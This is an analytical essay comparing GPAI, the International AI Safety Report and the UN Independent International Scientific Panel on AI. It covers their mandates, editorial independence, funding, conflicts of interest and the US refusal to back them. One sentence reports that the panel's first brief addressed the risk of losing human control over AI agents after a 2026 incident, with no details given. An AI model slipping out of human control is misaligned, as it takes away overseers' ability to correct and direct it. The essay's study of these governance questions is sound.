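
The Global Partnership kept the idea of bringing governments, scientists, companies and civil society together, along with the centres and the practical side of the plan. Macron had wanted to involve the OECD, and it became more involved than he can have intended. Membership spread well beyond the rich democracies that first discussed the panel.

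The plan already had gaps that US opposition can't explain, such as the missing budget and the lack of rules for choosing experts. GPAI filled some of them with an appointment process, voting rules and a requirement that experts declare they had no conflicts of interest. Money was its weakest point, but the IPCC also relies on voluntary contributions and has produced assessments for more than three decades. Governments that fund the IPCC know which report they will get, and neither the IPAI's founders nor GPAI ever offered them anything so definite.

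## What later scientific panels did differently

Since 2023, governments have set up two bodies to produce specific reports. One writes the International AI Safety Report, which assesses what the most capable AI systems can do, the risks they pose and how to manage those risks. The other, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Scientific Panel), also covers AI's benefits and its wider effects on society, and works for all 193 UN member states. Both review existing research and leave policy to governments, so they are much closer to the IPCC than GPAI was.

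Yoshua Bengio co-chaired GPAI's working group on responsible AI and later became chair of the Safety Report. In March 2026, he became co-chair of the UN panel, a post he shares with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The British government commissioned the Safety Report at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, according to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks* (2024), a paper by Pouget, Dennis and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. An interim version followed in May 2024, and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. UN members agreed in September 2024 to create their own panel, and the General Assembly set the panel's terms on 26 August 2025.

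### Who controls the text

The Safety Report draws on advice from governments but does not need their approval. Its second edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of more than 30 writers with "full discretion" over the content. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser, and these advisers gave "technical feedback only". The writers consider the comments and use them where they think it appropriate, which is a looser duty than IPCC authors have.

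A government that dislikes the result can object without stopping publication. In 2024, Ireland's adviser recorded a concern that the tone of the interim version was "excessively negative", as Pouget and colleagues note.

But the writers' freedom depends heavily on one government. Britain alone set the procedures for the first edition, and it gave the chair full editorial control. Britain's AI Security Institute still provides the secretariat, together with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. GPAI similarly depended on Canada and France.

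Governments choose the experts on the UN's AI panel but do not control what it writes. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the Secretary-General holds an open call and recommends 40 people, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. According to the United Nations' *FAQ*, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and the panel's findings "are not subject to UN review or approval". The plans for the IPAI had left open how experts would be chosen.

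Governments argued over how independent the panel should be. Oweke, who is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. He recalls that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they passed a vague resolution. They left the panel to write its own rules of procedure, whereas governments jointly decide the IPCC's rules.

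When the Assembly appointed the members in February 2026, the British representative urged them to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Five months later, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, complained that the panel's first report still did not explain how members decide what to write when they disagree. The panel is supposed to document scientific disagreement as well as consensus, but it presented a "broad consensus" with a note that no member had to endorse every point.

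If the panel did smooth over its disagreements, it did so without the pressure from governments that IPCC authors face. Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so her criticism is unlikely to come from hostility to the idea.

### Mandate and speed

The UN panel moved quickly once it had members. It first met on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report 120 days later, on 1 July, in time for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly UN meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). The report is 58 pages long and has 386 references. More than five months had passed between the founding resolution and the members' appointment, which was longer than the panel took to write the report.

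The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warns above all that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. It also describes a dilemma for policymakers, who need evidence before they act but may get it too late.

The UN panel wrote its report in four months, so it has had less checking than an IPCC report. The UN had announced a full annual report for July, but the panel delivered a preliminary one and was to consult outside experts more widely afterwards. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The Safety Report covers a narrower subject and took about a year from planning to publication. More than 100 experts contributed to it, and specialists, companies and civil society groups reviewed drafts.

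Both bodies have a clearer task than the IPAI, which was meant to assess AI and also encourage its adoption. The UN panel can also choose subjects that governments would rather avoid. It must produce an annual report and may add shorter thematic briefs "as it deems necessary", whereas the IPAI would have written reports at its members' request. The first brief, published on 21 September 2026, covered the risk of losing human control over AI agents in light of an incident that summer involving the AI companies OpenAI and Hugging Face, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026).

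The panel is not allowed to cover military AI. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, seems to have overlooked this limit when he told a reporter in February that he hoped the panel would clarify how AI was being used as a weapon.

Tucker and colleagues object to the panel's choice of subjects as well as its procedures. They think the preliminary report gives too much prominence to the most advanced AI and to catastrophic risks, and covers the harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They point out that this emphasis matches the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. The complaint is only partly fair, because the summary of risks begins with present harms such as sexual deepfakes and damage to users' mental health, and two of the seven chapters of findings cover human rights, democracy, culture and children. But the panel has not explained how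 it ranked its subjects, and a first brief on loss of control is unlikely to have reassured these critics.

The two bodies have divided the work to some extent. The 2025 Safety Report also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks from the most advanced systems, partly to complement the UN panel's broader assessment.

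### Going ahead without the United States

The US government opposes the UN panel and did not back the 2026 Safety Report. Michael Kratsios, who explained the American decision to join GPAI in 2020, now directs the White House science office. In September 2025 he told the UN that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety*.

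A month earlier, the General Assembly had created the panel without a vote. When the members came up for appointment in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach" and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" new technologies. The panel has no power to regulate anything. US officials made much the same complaint about the IPAI in 2019 and 2020, and it had no such power either.

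The United States is also missing from the list of countries that nominated advisers to the 2026 Safety Report, although the US Department of Commerce was listed in the first edition. Bengio said that the US government commented on earlier drafts of the second edition but declined to sign the final version.

The plans for the UN panel and the Safety Report did not have to change as a result. The IPAI's planned launch at the G7 had needed American consent, but a majority was enough to appoint the UN panel, and the Safety Report never required every government to agree.

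The refusal also did not keep Americans out. Two of the 40 UN panel members are from the United States, the most the rules allow for any country. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed drafts of the Safety Report. The refusal is more likely to affect how the findings are used. According to the UN panel, the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers. Its government is the best placed to act on a warning about the companies that use them.

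### Money, staff and conflicts of interest

The UN panel's funding is less secure than its status suggests. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which must be public. When Guterres announced the candidates, a journalist reminded him that the UN was running out of money and asked how it could support a new panel. He replied that there would be "a lot of possibilities of finding funding" (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

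The panel has since thanked four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. It did not say how much each gave, and neither the panel nor the UN appears to have published a total budget.

The panel's staff are mostly on loan from other parts of the UN. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology, coordinates the secretariat through his Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO supply some of the staff. The preliminary report lists 21 people in all, including nine rapporteurs from across the UN system. Three editors from the United Nations University helped with the drafting. To protect the panel's independence, the editors answer to its members on content and to the university only on administrative matters.

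Oweke writes that governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to Gill's office. UN agencies compete for mandates and money, and governments preferred to draw on an inter-agency group. As a compromise, several agencies take part and the office coordinates. Tucker and colleagues want a clearer separation because the office has its own policy aims.

Conflicts of interest are a harder problem for an AI panel than for the IPCC, because many leading AI researchers work for AI companies or receive money from them. Four of the UN panel's 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to Oweke. Members' ties to governments have also raised concerns. Ukraine's representative questioned the appointment of the expert Russia had nominated, citing close links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank.

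In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the panel had assessed. Ahmed also reported that the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. The UN's published position is that members serve as individuals and must disclose any financial, professional or personal interest that could create a conflict.

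Such ties do not prove that anyone changed a finding, and a report whose main warning is that safeguards are falling behind does little to favor AI companies. But outsiders could not check when the report was released, because the panel had not published its members' declarations. Tucker and colleagues point out that the IPCC also keeps its declarations confidential, but that a standing committee reviews them. They recommend that the UN panel set up a similar committee and also publish the declarations.

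### Whose advice the UN took

In 2024, while UN members were still negotiating, two American think tanks gave different advice. Brookings cited GPAI's troubles in arguing against a new organisation. It wanted the UN to bring together the many groups already working on AI and to use or adapt an existing body with a good record. Pouget and colleagues thought that no single body could be inclusive, fast and rigorous at once, because a wide membership slows the work and relying strictly on peer-reviewed research leaves out much of what companies know about their newest systems. They therefore proposed two reports, one from the UN and one from independent scientists. In June 2026, when the panel was already at work, Oweke warned that a panel completely isolated from governments may produce findings that policymakers ignore.

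| Source | Advice | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brookings | Use or adapt an existing body | The UN created a new panel, with staff from existing agencies |
| Brookings | Guarantee any new body $5 million to $7 million a year for five years | Voluntary gifts and existing UN resources, with no published total |
| Pouget and colleagues | A yearly report by independent scientists on advanced AI, with a permanent home | The Safety Report continues, but its secretariat is still in Britain and at Mila |
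| Pouget and colleagues | A broad UN report every few years, written with deep government involvement | A broad UN report every year, without government approval |
| Oweke | Balance scientific independence with responsiveness to governments | Governments question the co-chairs and discuss the report, but do not review drafts |

The UN partly followed the Carnegie paper. There are now two reports with different scopes, but scientists control both. The slower, IPCC-style assessment that Pouget and colleagues wanted from the UN does not exist. They had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might water down the material on risk and still fail to win over governments.

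The first part of that warning has not come true, since critics of the preliminary report complain that it pays too much attention to catastrophic risk. The second part is still open. The General Assembly questioned the co-chairs on 19 June, according to the European Union's *EU Statement* (2026), and delegates in Geneva discussed the findings under four themes, according to the ITU. Because these meetings were planned from the start, they show only that governments will give the panel a hearing, not that any government has changed its policy. GPAI's experts could not count on such a hearing outside GPAI's own membership.

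The two reports also have people in common. Bengio leads both, and two other members of the UN panel, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 Safety Report. Both use the phrase "evidence dilemma" for the problem of acting before the facts are clear. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing some experts, and doing so probably helped the UN panel start quickly. But a government that finds the same warning in both reports should not count it as two fully independent opinions.

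Brookings' advice on money is the part the UN most clearly ignored, and the early results can't show whether that was a mistake. The panel may not have long to prove its worth. Its members serve until February 2029, but the General Assembly can reconsider the panel's mandate at a review in 2027, by which time the panel will probably have published only one full annual report.
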